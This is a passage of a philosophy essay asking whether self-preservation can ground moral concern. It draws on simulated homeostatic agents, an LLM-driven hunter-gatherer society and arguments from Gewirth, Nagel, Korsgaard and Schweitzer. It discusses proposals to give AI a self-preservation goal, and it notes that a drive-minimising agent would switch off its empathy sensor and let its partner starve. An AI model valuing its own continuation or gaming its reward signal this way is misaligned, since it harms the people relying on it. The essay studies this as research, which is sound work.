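The idea relies on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its internal states within the range it needs to survive. A person whose temperature falls, for example, shivers, feels cold and looks for a sweater. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued that intelligent machines should have vulnerable bodies and a goal of self-preservation. Kelkar (2021), in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, wrote that the effort to postpone death is one of the forces behind human morality,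 and that it is unclear whether artificial agents could become moral without a goal of self-preservation.

Kelkar's remark suggests that self-preservation may be necessary for morality. A more hopeful hypothesis is that it is also sufficient, so a machine that maintains its own body would come to care what happens to others. This hypothesis is interesting only if homeostasis is defined fairly narrowly. Kelkar counts career goals and New Year's resolutions among the things the brain regulates. By that definition, a woman who looks after her friend because she wants him to be well is maintaining herself, and the hypothesis is trivially true. The agents in the experiments, however, regulate only their energy.

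### Two agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man (2024) tested the hypothesis in three simulated environments in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, and extended the work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They modelled the simplest environment on a study by the primatologist Frans de Waal, who found that brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh shared food when only one of them could reach it.

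In the simulation, an agent called the possessor chooses at each step whether to eat or to pass food to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent has either high or low energy. An agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step, and it then stays low until it gets food. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both.

The possessor starts with no tendency to help. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that lead to more reward. Its reward depends on its "drive", a number that measures how far its energy is from the desired level. When the drive falls, the possessor gets a reward. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 training runs in each:

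- *None.* The possessor responds only to its own energy.
- *Cognitive.* It also sees its partner's energy, but this doesn't affect its drive.
- *Affective.* It can't see its partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive counts towards its own.
- *Full.* It sees its partner's energy, and half of the partner's drive counts towards its own.

Possessors in the "none" condition rarely passed food, and seeing the partner's energy made little difference. In the affective condition they passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it, and both agents stayed well fed. In the full condition they passed it more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

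The reward explains these results. Yoshida and Man set the drive at −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when energy is high, and at −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when it is low. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low. If the possessor eats, its energy is certain to stay high. If it passes the food, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. Without coupling, nothing offsets that rise, even if the possessor can see that its partner's energy is low. With coupling, feeding the partner lowers the possessor's drive by half of the partner's 2.94 drop, or 1.47, which is more than the expected rise of 0.29.

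The failure to help in this environment was predictable because, as Yoshida and Man themselves point out, a possessor concerned only with its own energy always does best to eat the food.

The agents without coupling weren't quite self-preservers. The partner's starvation ended the episode for both, so an agent with food that wanted to survive as long as possible would have had a selfish reason to feed its partner. But the agents weren't rewarded for surviving. Once well fed, an agent got no reward for staying that way and no penalty when the episode ended. The experiment shows that regulating one's own energy doesn't lead to helping. An agent that aimed at survival might have helped here, but only as long as its own survival depended on its partner's.

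### Carrying food and reading distress

In the second environment, the partner is trapped at one end of a row of five positions, and the food is at the other end. The possessor has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous quantity with a target of 0. Each agent loses 0.003 at every step and gains 0.1 from a piece of food. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

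Both agents can move in the third environment, a two-dimensional field. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until the other brings it food. Accidents can also immobilise an agent, with a probability of 0.0005 at each step. Either agent might therefore need rescuing, like the two occupants who exchanged promises about the cellar. These agents couldn't make promises, and they learned to rescue each other only with coupling. In one episode, an agent collected food and brought it to its immobilised partner, which could then move again.

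A real animal can't read another's energy level directly. In the 2025 study, Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its internal state in the same way for both agents. The possessor learned to work out its own state from its expression, and then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression.

Yoshida and Man measured how long both agents stayed alive in the row of five positions. Possessors that inferred their partner's state without being coupled to it kept both agents alive for an average of 342 steps. A partner that starts at 0 and never eats would last about 333, so these possessors barely helped. With coupling alone the average was 2,147 steps, and with both coupling and inference it was 2,812. Coupled possessors that hadn't learned to read expressions did worse, but still averaged more than 1,100 steps. The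 researchers hadn't expected this and think it needs further study.

This method assumes that the partner shows hunger in the same way as the possessor. A possessor using it would misread an agent built differently and could learn nothing from an unconscious stranger who shows no distress.

### Relieving one's own distress

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the contrast with a much simpler agent, which doesn't learn but predicts how each action would affect its own internal state. In a one-step version of the food problem, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. It passes the food only if its partner's distress counts at least 0.91 times as much as its own. Without this coupling, it eats the food and ends up at 0.79, while its partner ends up at 0.19. With strong enough coupling, the agent ends up at 0.54 and its partner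 at 0.44, so helping leaves the agent with less energy than eating would.

The simulation has no random element, so the rates of helping were exact. Agents without coupling never helped and coupled agents always did, both in this problem and in a longer one where the agent had to carry food down a corridor. When Sanyal switched the coupling off, or fed it a false reading of the partner's energy, the agents stopped helping.

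Coupling didn't always produce help. When Sanyal made living and moving use more energy and food provide less, the agent didn't rescue its partner at any coupling strength up to 1. This is discouraging, since moral rules about sharing matter most when there isn't enough to go round.

Sanyal doesn't regard the result as evidence of empathy or altruism, but does distinguish coupling from rewarding the agent for its partner's welfare. Under coupling, the agent still judges its actions only by its own predicted state, and the partner's distress matters because it disturbs that state.

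This distinction makes the agent's concern for its partner look worse. Suppose we gave Yoshida and Man's possessor a switch that disconnected it from its partner. While the partner is hungry, half of the partner's drive, about 1.50, is added to the possessor's. Feeding the partner removes 1.47 of that and carries a risk, whereas the switch removes all of it without risk. An agent that only wants to lower its own drive should therefore use the switch and let its partner starve, but one that valued its partner's welfare directly wouldn't, because the switch doesn't feed the partner.

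According to one story, Hobbes gave money to a poor old man and explained that the man's misery had pained him, so the gift relieved them both. The gift helped the old man whatever its motive, but if Hobbes wanted only relief, he could have got it more easily by taking another street.

### Why helping evolves

Yoshida and Man chose the strength of the coupling themselves, so their experiments don't explain where such a tendency comes from in animals. Biologists have two main explanations, kin selection and reciprocity.

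Kin selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c* (Hamilton's rule), where *r* is the helper's relatedness to the recipient, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. In some bird species, such as the Florida scrub jay, young adults stay with their parents and help to feed the next brood. Suppose a young bird who helps raises two fewer chicks of her own, but her parents raise five more. Her relatedness to each parent is one half, so *rb* is 2.5, which is more than 2, and a gene for helping can spread. If she helped unrelated neighbours instead, *r* would be about zero and no benefit to them would be large enough.

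The coupled possessor follows a similar rule, passing food when the coupling strength times its partner's relief exceeds its own expected loss. Natural selection could therefore produce animals that are more distressed by the hunger of closer relatives. But kin selection can favour even an animal that dies for its siblings, so its explanation of such help does not depend on the helper preserving itself.

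Reciprocity explains some help between unrelated animals. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that helping can evolve if recipients later return it. A vampire bat starves after about three days without blood, and a bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry companion, especially one that has fed it before. Such help does serve the helper's survival if the two are likely enough to meet again, as with the neighbours who exchanged supplies. A helper can also benefit through reputation, when third parties prefer to help those they have seen helping others.

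Under either explanation, an animal gains nothing by helping an unrelated stranger it will never meet again. It may still help, because a tendency that evolved among relatives and neighbours can respond to anyone who shows the same signs of distress. People do rescue strangers. Biology can explain such a rescue as a side effect of a generally useful tendency, but that doesn't settle whether the rescuer had a good reason to help.

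### A simulated society of hunters

These explanations concern whole populations over many generations, which the experiments with two agents left out. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, simulated a small society of hunter-gatherers in which large language models chose the agents' actions. They instructed each agent to be one of four types:

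- *Selfish* agents want only to live long and have many children, and do nothing for the children they have.
- *Kin-focused* agents care for their relatives and may rob or kill anyone else.
- *Reciprocal* agents also care about those outside the family who will care about them in return.
- *Universal* agents care about everyone and never rob or fight, even when someone has hurt them.

Each simulation began with two agents of each type and lasted up to 80 steps. Agents gained health points by gathering plants or hunting, and lost them through injuries and simply by staying alive. An agent died when it ran out of points or reached the age of 20. Having a child used up 10 points, but the child started with only 3 and usually needed food from a parent. Hunting yielded more food than gathering, but agents usually had to cooperate to hunt safely.

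The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members at the end. More than one type could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Costly communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

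Kin-focused families did best when food was plentiful, partly because universal agents helped them. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents shared it with each other and excluded those who didn't contribute. When the agents' types were hidden, reciprocal agents mistook some cooperative agents for selfish ones. Universal agents didn't need to judge others' types because they helped everyone.

To make communication costly, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents one round of messages before each chance to hunt or gather, instead of two. In one run, four agents attacked the same animal without agreeing on a plan, and none of them got the food. Selfish agents survived in only one of the four runs with costly communication, and reciprocal agents survived in three. These counts contradict the report in *Morality*, a web page about the project, that higher communication costs favour selfish strategies.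 They also don't fit Zhou and colleagues' own suggestion that selfish agents may outcompete moral ones when communication is costly. But with so few runs, the difference could easily be luck.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the main driver of survival and that every setting strongly disfavours selfishness. Across the 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12 and selfish agents in 4, which fits that conclusion. But when food was plentiful, reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones.

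The reciprocal agents' success also has a disturbing side, because a disposition to cooperate can evidently help agents survive partly by making them better at getting rid of outsiders. At the first step of one run with scarce food, a reciprocal agent proposed killing the two selfish agents because of their type. Both were dead by step 15, one of them after the other selfish agent had repeatedly attacked it.

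### What the instructions and training may explain

The simulation can't show that self-preserving agents come to care about others, because most of them were already instructed to care. A language model that judged the agents' types from their behaviour was right 89 per cent of the time, so the agents mostly followed their instructions. The instructions also put selfish families at a disadvantage by telling the parents not to help children who would probably starve without them. The first agents began at age 10 and died by 20, so only their lines of descendants, not the agents themselves, could last all 80 steps.

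The instructions also encouraged some of the social behaviour that Zhou and colleagues describe as emerging from the agents' interactions. Every agent had to keep a record of whether the successful hunter had shared the meat fairly, with a space for planning retaliation. Because this record prompted agents to consider retaliation, it is less surprising that they punished greed.

Training could explain more of the results. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories in which selfish people come to a bad end and much theory about reciprocity. An agent playing a selfish hunter may attack other selfish hunters because that is how such characters behave in books. In a different simulation, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) found that the development of cooperation varied greatly with the language model used. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents scored well above those of Gemini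 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than those of GPT-4o agents.

Zhou and colleagues partly address this concern by repeating the plentiful setting with two other models, where kin-focused agents were again the most frequent survivors. The result is therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of one model. But all three models learned from human writing, so the check can't rule out a shared influence from that writing, and it covers only one of the four settings.

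### Causing concern and justifying it

Even if better experiments showed that every self-preserving agent eventually came to care about strangers, they would show only that self-preservation causes moral concern, not that it justifies that concern. Similarly, a child may believe that seven and five make twelve because her teacher praised her for saying so. The praise explains why she believes it but doesn't show that it is true, which she would have to check by counting.

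The same gap appears when we change the strength of the coupling. At 0.5, Yoshida and Man's possessor feeds its partner. At 0 it ignores the partner, and at −0.5 the partner's hunger would lower the possessor's own drive. All three agents would regulate themselves equally well. The experiments can show what each would do, but they don't show that 0.5 is the strength an agent *ought* to have.

Causal results can still matter to ethics. If self-preserving agents were incapable of caring about others, there would be little point in telling them that they should, and the coupled agents are at least evidence that self-regulation and reliable help can go together. A person's distress may also draw her attention to reasons she would otherwise miss. Eyesight presumably evolved because it helped animals survive, and it still shows us what is really there. Sympathy might likewise have evolved because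 it was useful and still reveal that a stranger's suffering matters. But then the reason to help would be the stranger's suffering, and self-preservation would only explain how the person came to notice it.

In the building, the agent may be unable to bring herself to unplug the stranger because the thought makes her feel sick. That might save his life. But if someone offered her a pill to take the feeling away, she would need a reason to refuse it, and the feeling can't be that reason if all she wants is to be rid of it.

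## Does claiming protection for myself commit me to protecting others?

An agent who took a pill to stop minding the stranger's death might still have a reason to leave his cable alone. If she thinks that he ought to leave her cable alone but that she may unplug his, she seems to hold him to a rule that she doesn't apply to herself, and the pill wouldn't change that. The generalisation argument builds on this demand for consistency.

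Parents use a simple version of this argument when they ask a child how she would like it if someone took *her* toys. The child can answer that she wouldn't like it, but that nobody is taking them. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that the child can't avoid claiming protection for herself, and that the reason behind her claim also covers other people. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show both in *Reason and Morality* (1978), which contains the most fully developed version of the argument.

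### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth starts from the fact that people act. An agent, in his sense, chooses freely what to do and does it for a purpose. He argues that anyone who does this must accept five things, on pain of contradiction:

1. I act for a purpose, which I regard as good.
2. I can't act successfully without freedom and wellbeing, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
3. So I must claim a right to them, which means that other people ought at least not to take them from me.
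4. The ground of my claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. So every agent has this right.

"Good" in step 1 means only that the agent thinks her purpose worth pursuing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that a burglar regards his burglary as good in this sense. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice. Wellbeing begins with life, health, food and shelter. Gewirth also includes protection from theft and broken promises, and things like education that increase what a person can do. Since a dead agent can't pursue anything, the argument gives everyone a claim to life, even someone who values life only as a means.

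Under step 4, the agent cannot base her right on being an engineer or on being cleverer than the stranger. If she did, Gewirth argues in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, she would have to admit that she would have no right if she lost that quality. But by step 3, every agent must claim the right whatever else is true of her, so being an agent has to be enough. He adds that people differ in how well they pursue their purposes, but that having purposes is not a matter of degree.

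If the argument works, it handles the five cases well. The partner who has mended the generator is still an agent, so he keeps his right to life. The undetectable betrayal would still violate the stranger's rights. Gewirth also thinks we must help people who can't secure these goods themselves, but only when we can do so without a comparable loss to ourselves, so nobody has to risk her life in the cellar. The unconscious stranger will have purposes when he wakes, which makes him what Gewirth calls a prospective agent. Someone who has permanently lost the abilities that agency requires has much weaker rights on this theory, which is harder to accept.

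### From "I need this" to "you ought not to take it"

Most critics accept that step 5 follows from step 4, and focus their objections on step 3. Gewirth defends step 3 by supposing that the agent denies having a right to freedom and wellbeing. She must then deny that other people ought to leave these alone. So she must accept that they may take them, and therefore that she may be left without them. But this contradicts her earlier acceptance that she *must* have them.

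He gives another version that suits self-preservation particularly well because it starts from a threat to the agent's life. Suppose she can save her life only by holding on to her cable. Then she ought to hold on. So she ought to be free to hold on, and other people ought not to stop her. Since her only reason for holding on is to stay alive, they also ought not to interfere with her life. They owe this to her, which means she has a right to it.

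A self-preserver can hardly deny that she ought to keep herself alive. But "I ought to be free to keep myself alive" can mean that she will survive only if nobody stops her, which is true. It can also mean that others have a reason not to stop her, and Gewirth needs this second meaning to reach his conclusion. Suppose two patients are bidding for the last dose of a drug that each needs to live. Each needs the other to stop bidding, without having to think that the other *ought* to stop.

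The alleged contradiction depends on the same ambiguity. "I must have fuel" means that the agent needs it. "He may take it" means that he would break no rule by taking it. Both can be true, and Hobbes thought both were true of everybody in the state of nature. Gewirth replies that "must" and "may" refer to the same standard, namely the agent's own needs. But then "he may not take my fuel" means only that taking it would frustrate her needs, and the stranger can accept that and still take it.

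Generalising gives different results depending on what the agent claims in the first place:

| What she claims for herself | What she must then grant the stranger |
|---|---|
| I have reason to guard my cable. | He has reason to guard his. |
| I want him to leave my cable alone. | It makes equal sense for him to want me to leave his alone. |
| My needs justify me in demanding that he leave it alone. | His needs justify him in making the same demand of me. |
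| He ought to leave it alone because I am an agent. | I ought to leave his alone because he is an agent. |

Only the last of the four claims protects the stranger, and the agent can make the first three without making the fourth. *Reason and Morality*, a dissertation that shares its title with Gewirth's book, makes the related criticism that Gewirth's appeal to consistency depends on a controversial view of what reasons for action are.

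### Needs, rights and rules

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams granted that if being a rational agent were enough to give one person a right, it would be enough for everybody, but he denied that a rational agent has to claim such a right. Her reasons for wanting her freedom, he argued, aren't in themselves reasons for anyone else to do anything. If wanting something were enough to support a right to it, she should also claim a right to succeed in whatever she was doing. She can't sensibly lay down a rule that lets others interfere with her, but she can want them not to interfere without laying down any rule.

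Alasdair MacIntyre objected that claiming a right is different from saying that one needs something. In his view, rights depend on socially established rules, which have existed only in some times and places. Claiming a right where there are no such rules would be like presenting a cheque in a society without money.

Gewirth has a good answer to the comparison with cheques. Slaves have claimed a right to freedom even when their masters recognised no such right, and everyone could understand what they meant. This shows that a person can claim a right without any agreement or accepted rule behind it. But the slaves were making moral claims, about what one human being owes another. Gewirth also needs to show that an agent who cares only about her own survival *must* claim a right.

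R. M. Hare raised the same difficulty in another way. He argued that if "ought" is prudential, telling other people that they ought to do something must mean that it would be in *their* interest, but leaving the agent alone may not be in their interest. In *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, Bauhn (2024) argues that Hare misunderstood Gewirth, who meant that the agent has a prudential reason for *saying* that others ought to leave her alone. Bauhn seems right about what Gewirth meant, but the problem remains. A beggar has a prudential reason to say that passers-by ought to give him money, but that doesn't show that they ought to.

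Bauhn's own defence is that a prudent person must think of herself as an agent in general. Because she doesn't know what she will want in ten years, she wants the freedom and wellbeing that she would need for any purpose. He argues that once she claims rights as an agent in general, she has to recognise that everyone else has the same rights. But she is planning only for the purposes she herself might have, and this doesn't make her a representative of everyone who has purposes.

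### Beyleveld's defence

Deryck Beyleveld has defended Gewirth for decades. In *Williams' False Dilemma*, he agrees that Williams refutes an argument, but says it isn't Gewirth's. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* also says that Williams and MacIntyre misrepresented Gewirth's argument. Williams's version starts from what every agent wants, while Beyleveld's starts from the principle that someone who has an end ought to take the necessary means to it or give it up. An agent who rejected this principle wouldn't understand what it is to act for a purpose. So each agent must accept that she ought to defend her freedom and wellbeing unless she is willing to lose them.

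This improves the argument because it begins with an "ought" that no agent can easily reject. It also answers Williams's point about particular projects, since an agent who gives up a project still needs the conditions for acting at all.

Beyleveld then argues that the agent must accept this "ought" simply because she is an agent, and that the stranger must accept the corresponding "ought" for the same reason. She must therefore recognise that agency gives each person's will sole authority over that person's life. If she unplugs the stranger against his will, she puts her own will in place of his.

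But the premises don't support everything that "authority" implies. Whether the stranger ought to guard his cable does depend on his will, because he has no reason to guard it if he no longer wants to live. It doesn't follow that his will also settles whether *she* may pull it out. Similarly, whether a chess player ought to protect her queen depends on whether she wants to win, but that gives her no authority over her opponent's moves.

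Colin Davies suggested in 1975 that an egoist could treat interference like any other obstacle. If an earthquake cuts the stranger's cable, he no longer ought to keep it plugged in, because he can't. The egoist could take the same view after cutting it herself. Beyleveld objects that this would make what the stranger ought to do depend on her will, when it should depend only on his. But what people ought to do often depends on what others have chosen to do. A driver who finds that her neighbour has blocked the road ought to take another route, and she can accept this without granting that he had any right to block it.

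In another argument, Beyleveld lists four attitudes an agent could take to unwilled interference with her freedom and wellbeing. She could think that it is required, that others have a right to interfere, that it is forbidden, or that no rule applies to it. She must oppose the interference, and Beyleveld argues that only the view that it is forbidden fits with this, because if no rule applied, she would be free not to oppose it. But if no rule applies, it follows only that no *rule* requires her to oppose it. She still has to oppose it to stay alive. Similarly, a goalkeeper has to oppose every shot at her goal without thinking that shooting is forbidden.

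*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes a version of Gewirth's argument written for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs step by step. Automated theorem provers helped to find and fix some minor problems, and the main inferences were valid. This makes a logical error less likely. But the program doesn't check whether the argument was translated correctly into logical symbols, and it can't establish that someone who says "I need this" has to accept a premise about what others ought to do.

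### Does the egoist contradict himself?

The critics' case suggests that someone could protect only himself without being inconsistent. He can accept that every agent has a reason to stay alive but deny that a stranger's reason to live gives him a reason to help. He treats all such reasons, including his own, as agent-relative, meaning that each person's reason to live is a reason only for that person.

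The Australian philosopher Brian Medlin argued in 1957 that nobody could coherently hold, as an ultimate principle, that everyone ought to look after his own interests and nobody else's. Hauptli (2013) sets out his reasoning in *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"*. Medlin thought that ultimate principles aren't true or false, and that people use them to express their desires and to try to produce similar desires in others. If Brian states this principle, he expresses a wish to come out on top and a lack of concern for Tom, but he also expresses a wish for *Tom* to come out on top and a lack of concern for Brian. Medlin thought someone with such incompatible desires wouldn't know what to do, and so couldn't use them as a principle, though he didn't call this a contradiction.

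He also asked why an egoist would want to convince anybody else of egoism. If Brian, an egoist, convinces Tom, then Tom will pursue his own advantage at Brian's expense.

John Hospers replied that the egoist might hope that each person *tries* to come out on top, like a spectator who enjoys a hard-fought match. This hope is consistent, but odd for a self-preserver, who would not want a hard-fought contest over her own survival.

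Jesse Kalin's reply was better, because it doesn't require the egoist to hope for anything of the kind. On his account, saying that Tom ought to do something means that Tom has conclusive reasons to do it, and we can believe that without wanting him to do it. Kalin compared this to chess, where a player may see that her opponent ought to move his bishop and put her king in check, but hope that he doesn't notice.

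If Kalin is right about "ought", Medlin's objection fails. The agent can think that the stranger ought to take her fuel if he can, and still lock the door. Kalin accepted that such an egoist would usually do better to keep his principle to himself. That makes egoism a poor public code, since a public code has to help people settle disputes and advise each other. But a principle can guide one person's choices without doing either.

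If the stranger unplugs the egoist, she can plead with him, threaten him or offer him money, but she can't consistently tell him that he is wronging her. Most people aren't prepared to give up that complaint. They resent being robbed or betrayed, and believe that the thief or traitor had a duty not to do it. If they believe he owed them that duty because they are people with lives of their own, they have made the last claim in the table and have to grant others the same protection. So the generalisation argument works against nearly everybody who cheats and steals. It fails against the few who wouldn't claim to be wronged if they were the victim, and a pure self-preserver could be one of them.

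### One person among others

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel looked for a fault in egoism that doesn't depend on what the egoist claims. He began with prudence. Suppose the agent saves fuel today because she will need it on the fifth day. She may not fear that day yet, but she would be mistaken to think that her reasons then have nothing to do with what she does now. Nagel thought this mistake amounts to failing to see the present as just one time among others, all equally real.

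Nagel thought that an egoist makes a similar mistake about people. The agent can describe the whole building, with its two occupants, one generator and too little fuel, without saying which occupant she is. When she thinks "I have a reason to get that fuel", the thought by itself inclines her to act. Nagel argued that she should be able to make the same judgement about the occupant she happens to be from the impersonal point of view, and that it should still have some power to move her. If it loses all its force when she leaves out the word "I", she doesn't see herself as one person among others who are equally real. He compared this to solipsism, the belief that only oneself exists. To avoid it, she must recognise a reason that doesn't mention her, such as that the fuel would keep someone alive, and this is as much a reason to keep the stranger alive as to keep herself alive.

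Nagel's comparison is a particular challenge for an ethics based on self-preservation. Someone who values her own survival can't dismiss a stranger's death just because she won't feel it now, since she doesn't feel her own future death now either. She has to explain why the boundary between people matters so much more than the boundary between today and next week.

Her natural answer is that she will be the person who needs the fuel next week, and she will never be the stranger. This explains how she can care about her future without caring about his, though it doesn't prove that the boundary between them should matter so much. She can also fully accept the impersonal description. A hiker may know everything on a map and still not know which way to walk until she learns where she is on it. When she finds out, she doesn't conclude that the other places are unreal. Similarly, the agent can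 believe that the stranger is as real as she is, and that each of them has a reason to survive, while acting only on her own reason.

Nagel later allowed, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), that some reasons are agent-relative. Someone who takes the impersonal point of view may well conclude that anyone's death is bad, which would give her a reason to save the stranger. But the self-preserver can take that point of view without reaching that conclusion.

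### Can a reason be private?

Korsgaard agrees with the critics that consistency alone isn't enough. In *The Sources of Normativity* she observes that consistency can make me admit your humanity matters to you as mine does to me, but this doesn't make yours matter to me. She thinks the mistake comes earlier, in supposing that a reason could belong to only one person.

Korsgaard draws on Wittgenstein's view that a word can't have a meaning only one person could ever understand, and argues that reasons are public in a similar way. If someone calls your name in the street, you can't easily hear it as mere noise. You have to stop or decide not to. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger and he begs you to stop, asking how you would like it if someone did that to you. Korsgaard says you can't carry on just as before. You can ignore him, but you have heard his words as a reason, and that gives them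 a claim on you.

Korsgaard's account describes ordinary conversation well. When a friend says her foot hurts, people slow down without first working out whether her pain should concern them. But understanding a reason is different from accepting it as one's own. A fraudster has to understand why his victim needs her savings, because he uses this to frighten her into moving them to his account. Her reasons are public in the sense that he can grasp and discuss them, but he treats them as facts about her, not as reasons for him to act. Korsgaard could say that he suppresses a response that anyone who understands the victim would have, and perhaps most fraudsters do. But that would be a claim about how people usually respond, and a pure self-preserver might have no such response to suppress.

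The argument so far concerns people who can talk to each other. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard extends moral concern to animals, starting from what we value when we pursue our own good. A person who seeks food, rest or warmth takes them to be worth having and expects others to respect that. She values them because she is a creature for whom things can go well or badly, not because she can reason, and animals are creatures of that kind too. So if she treats her own good as something others have to take into account, she has to treat theirs the same way. Korsgaard concludes that animals are ends in themselves, although only rational beings can make laws for one another.

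This gives the generalisation argument a much better scope. Gewirth's fourth step bases the claim on being an agent with purposes, which leaves him little argument for protecting a newborn baby or a dog. Korsgaard's basis covers both. It doesn't cover plants, because she thinks nothing can matter to an oak itself, even though water is good for it.

Korsgaard relies on the idea that when I pursue my good, I take it to be good absolutely, so that everyone has reason to care about it. G. E. Moore argued similarly that egoists contradict themselves. He thought that calling something "my good" means that it is good that I have it, which would give everyone a reason to promote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an egoist can treat "good for me" as a separate idea from "good, and located in me". A cat stalking a bird doesn't seem to think that its meal is good absolutely.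 A person can ask whether her survival matters from anyone else's point of view, and may hope that it does, but she can go on eating without deciding that it does.

### Reverence for every will to live

The theologian Albert Schweitzer tried to get from self-preservation to ethics more directly. In *Civilization and Ethics* (1923), he wrote that the most immediate fact in anyone's awareness is that he is alive and wants to live, surrounded by other life that also wants to live. He thought philosophy should begin with this fact rather than with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". A person who thinks about it, he argued, feels compelled to give every will to live the same reverence that he gives his own. Schweitzer concluded that it is good to preserve and encourage life, and bad to destroy or obstruct it.

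Schweitzer's ethics included insects and plants. He thought a farmer may mow a whole meadow to feed his cows, but shouldn't thoughtlessly knock the head off a single flower by the road on his way home. Schweitzer accepted that no one can live without killing. He was glad to have new drugs for sleeping sickness, but when he saw the germs under his microscope he reflected that he was sacrificing their lives to save others. He rescued a young fish eagle, and then had to kill small fish every day to feed it.

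Schweitzer's ethics has the widest scope in this group, which makes it hard to apply. He refused to rank lives as more or less valuable, and left each person to decide, with a sense of responsibility, which life to sacrifice. The two occupants of the building both want to live, so his principle requires the agent to regret causing the stranger's death but does not clearly forbid her to cause it. A germ also has no will in the ordinary sense, though it maintains itself as an oak does.

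The step from recognizing another being's will to live to revering it also lacks an argument. A fox hunting a hare may rely on the hare's wanting to live, since that is why the hare runs where it does. Noticing that others share her will to live can make a person more sympathetic, but it can also make her better at predicting them. Schweitzer sometimes wrote that in devotion to other beings, a person's will to live experiences itself as one with theirs. If that is the reason for reverence, he has moved to the enlarged-self view.

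### Does self-preservation still do the work?

Even if one of these arguments succeeds and gives the agent a reason to spare the stranger, that reason might no longer be based on her own survival.

Gewirth's argument depends on an agent having purposes, whatever they are, and on the premise that having them gives a person a claim on others. It clearly doesn't depend on self-preservation. Imagine a woman who wants to finish a letter tonight and doesn't mind dying tomorrow. She needs freedom and wellbeing until the letter is done, so the argument applies to her as much as to someone who wants to live to a hundred. Beyleveld says explicitly that an agent doesn't have to want to go on being one. A bacterium preserves itself all the time, but the argument doesn't apply to it, because it has no purposes of the kind Gewirth means and claims nothing.

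Nagel's argument would apply to any reason, including a reason to relieve a headache. Survival is relevant to it only because anyone trying to survive has to be prudent, and Nagel compares prudence with concern for others.

Self-preservation plays a larger part in Korsgaard's account of animals. What is good for a creature depends largely on what it needs to stay alive and well, so facts about self-maintenance help determine what we owe it. But they don't explain why we owe it anything. For that, Korsgaard needs the claim that a creature's good matters absolutely, and Schweitzer needs reverence for life.

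A defender might reply that the agent would never reach this conclusion without starting from concern for her own life. That may be true, but once she accepts that his being an agent, or a creature with a good of its own, is enough to make unplugging him wrong, it would still be wrong even if she stopped caring about her own survival.

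## How does respect for other agents differ from using them well?

Suppose a stranger is mending a generator that an agent needs to survive. If she respects him, she treats his standing as a limit on what she may do to him, so she doesn't have to work out how his survival affects hers. If she is only using him well, she may treat him much the same way while he is mending the generator. But once looking after him no longer benefits her, she has a reason to keep protecting him only if she respects him.

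Respect also differs from giving his interests weight. Suppose the agent counts every life equally, and two more patients arrive whose ventilators could both run on the fuel that the stranger is using. If she only adds up lives, she should unplug him. Unlike on the resource view, she counts his death as a real loss, but the gain to the other two outweighs it. Respect sets a limit that rules out killing him before she compares gains and losses. Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints". They can seem paradoxical, since they may forbid her to kill one person even to stop someone else from killing two. A defender can reply that the limit governs what she may do to this man, who hasn't agreed to die for the others, rather than how many killings happen in the world. Many defenders would still let her unplug him if a whole city's survival depended on it.

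### Using people and merely using them

The best-known limit of this kind is Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). It requires people to use humanity, in themselves or in anyone else, always at the same time as an end and "never merely as a means". Kant used "humanity" to mean, roughly, the capacity to set oneself ends and reason about them. *Never Merely as a Means* points out that the formula doesn't prohibit using people as means. When the stranger mends the generator for the agent and she hands him the tools, each uses the other.

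Kant's example of merely using someone is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he won't. The lender can't agree to what is really happening, because the trick works only if he doesn't know about it. The same is true of the stranger in the undetectable betrayal. He agreed to equal shares, and he couldn't have agreed to an arrangement in which the agent only pretends to take half.

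Defining "mere" use in general is harder. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *How to Treat Persons* lists four accounts that the philosopher Samuel Kerstein criticises. On these accounts, a person uses others merely as means if they can't share her end, if they have no opportunity to consent, if consenting wouldn't be rational for them, or if they don't in fact consent. Each seems to have counterexamples. A chess player can't share her opponent's end of beating her. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim gives him no opportunity to consent, and a burglar doesn't consent to his arrest. The rational consent test depends on what rationality requires. If it requires the stranger only to look after his own survival, the test leads back to the contract view.

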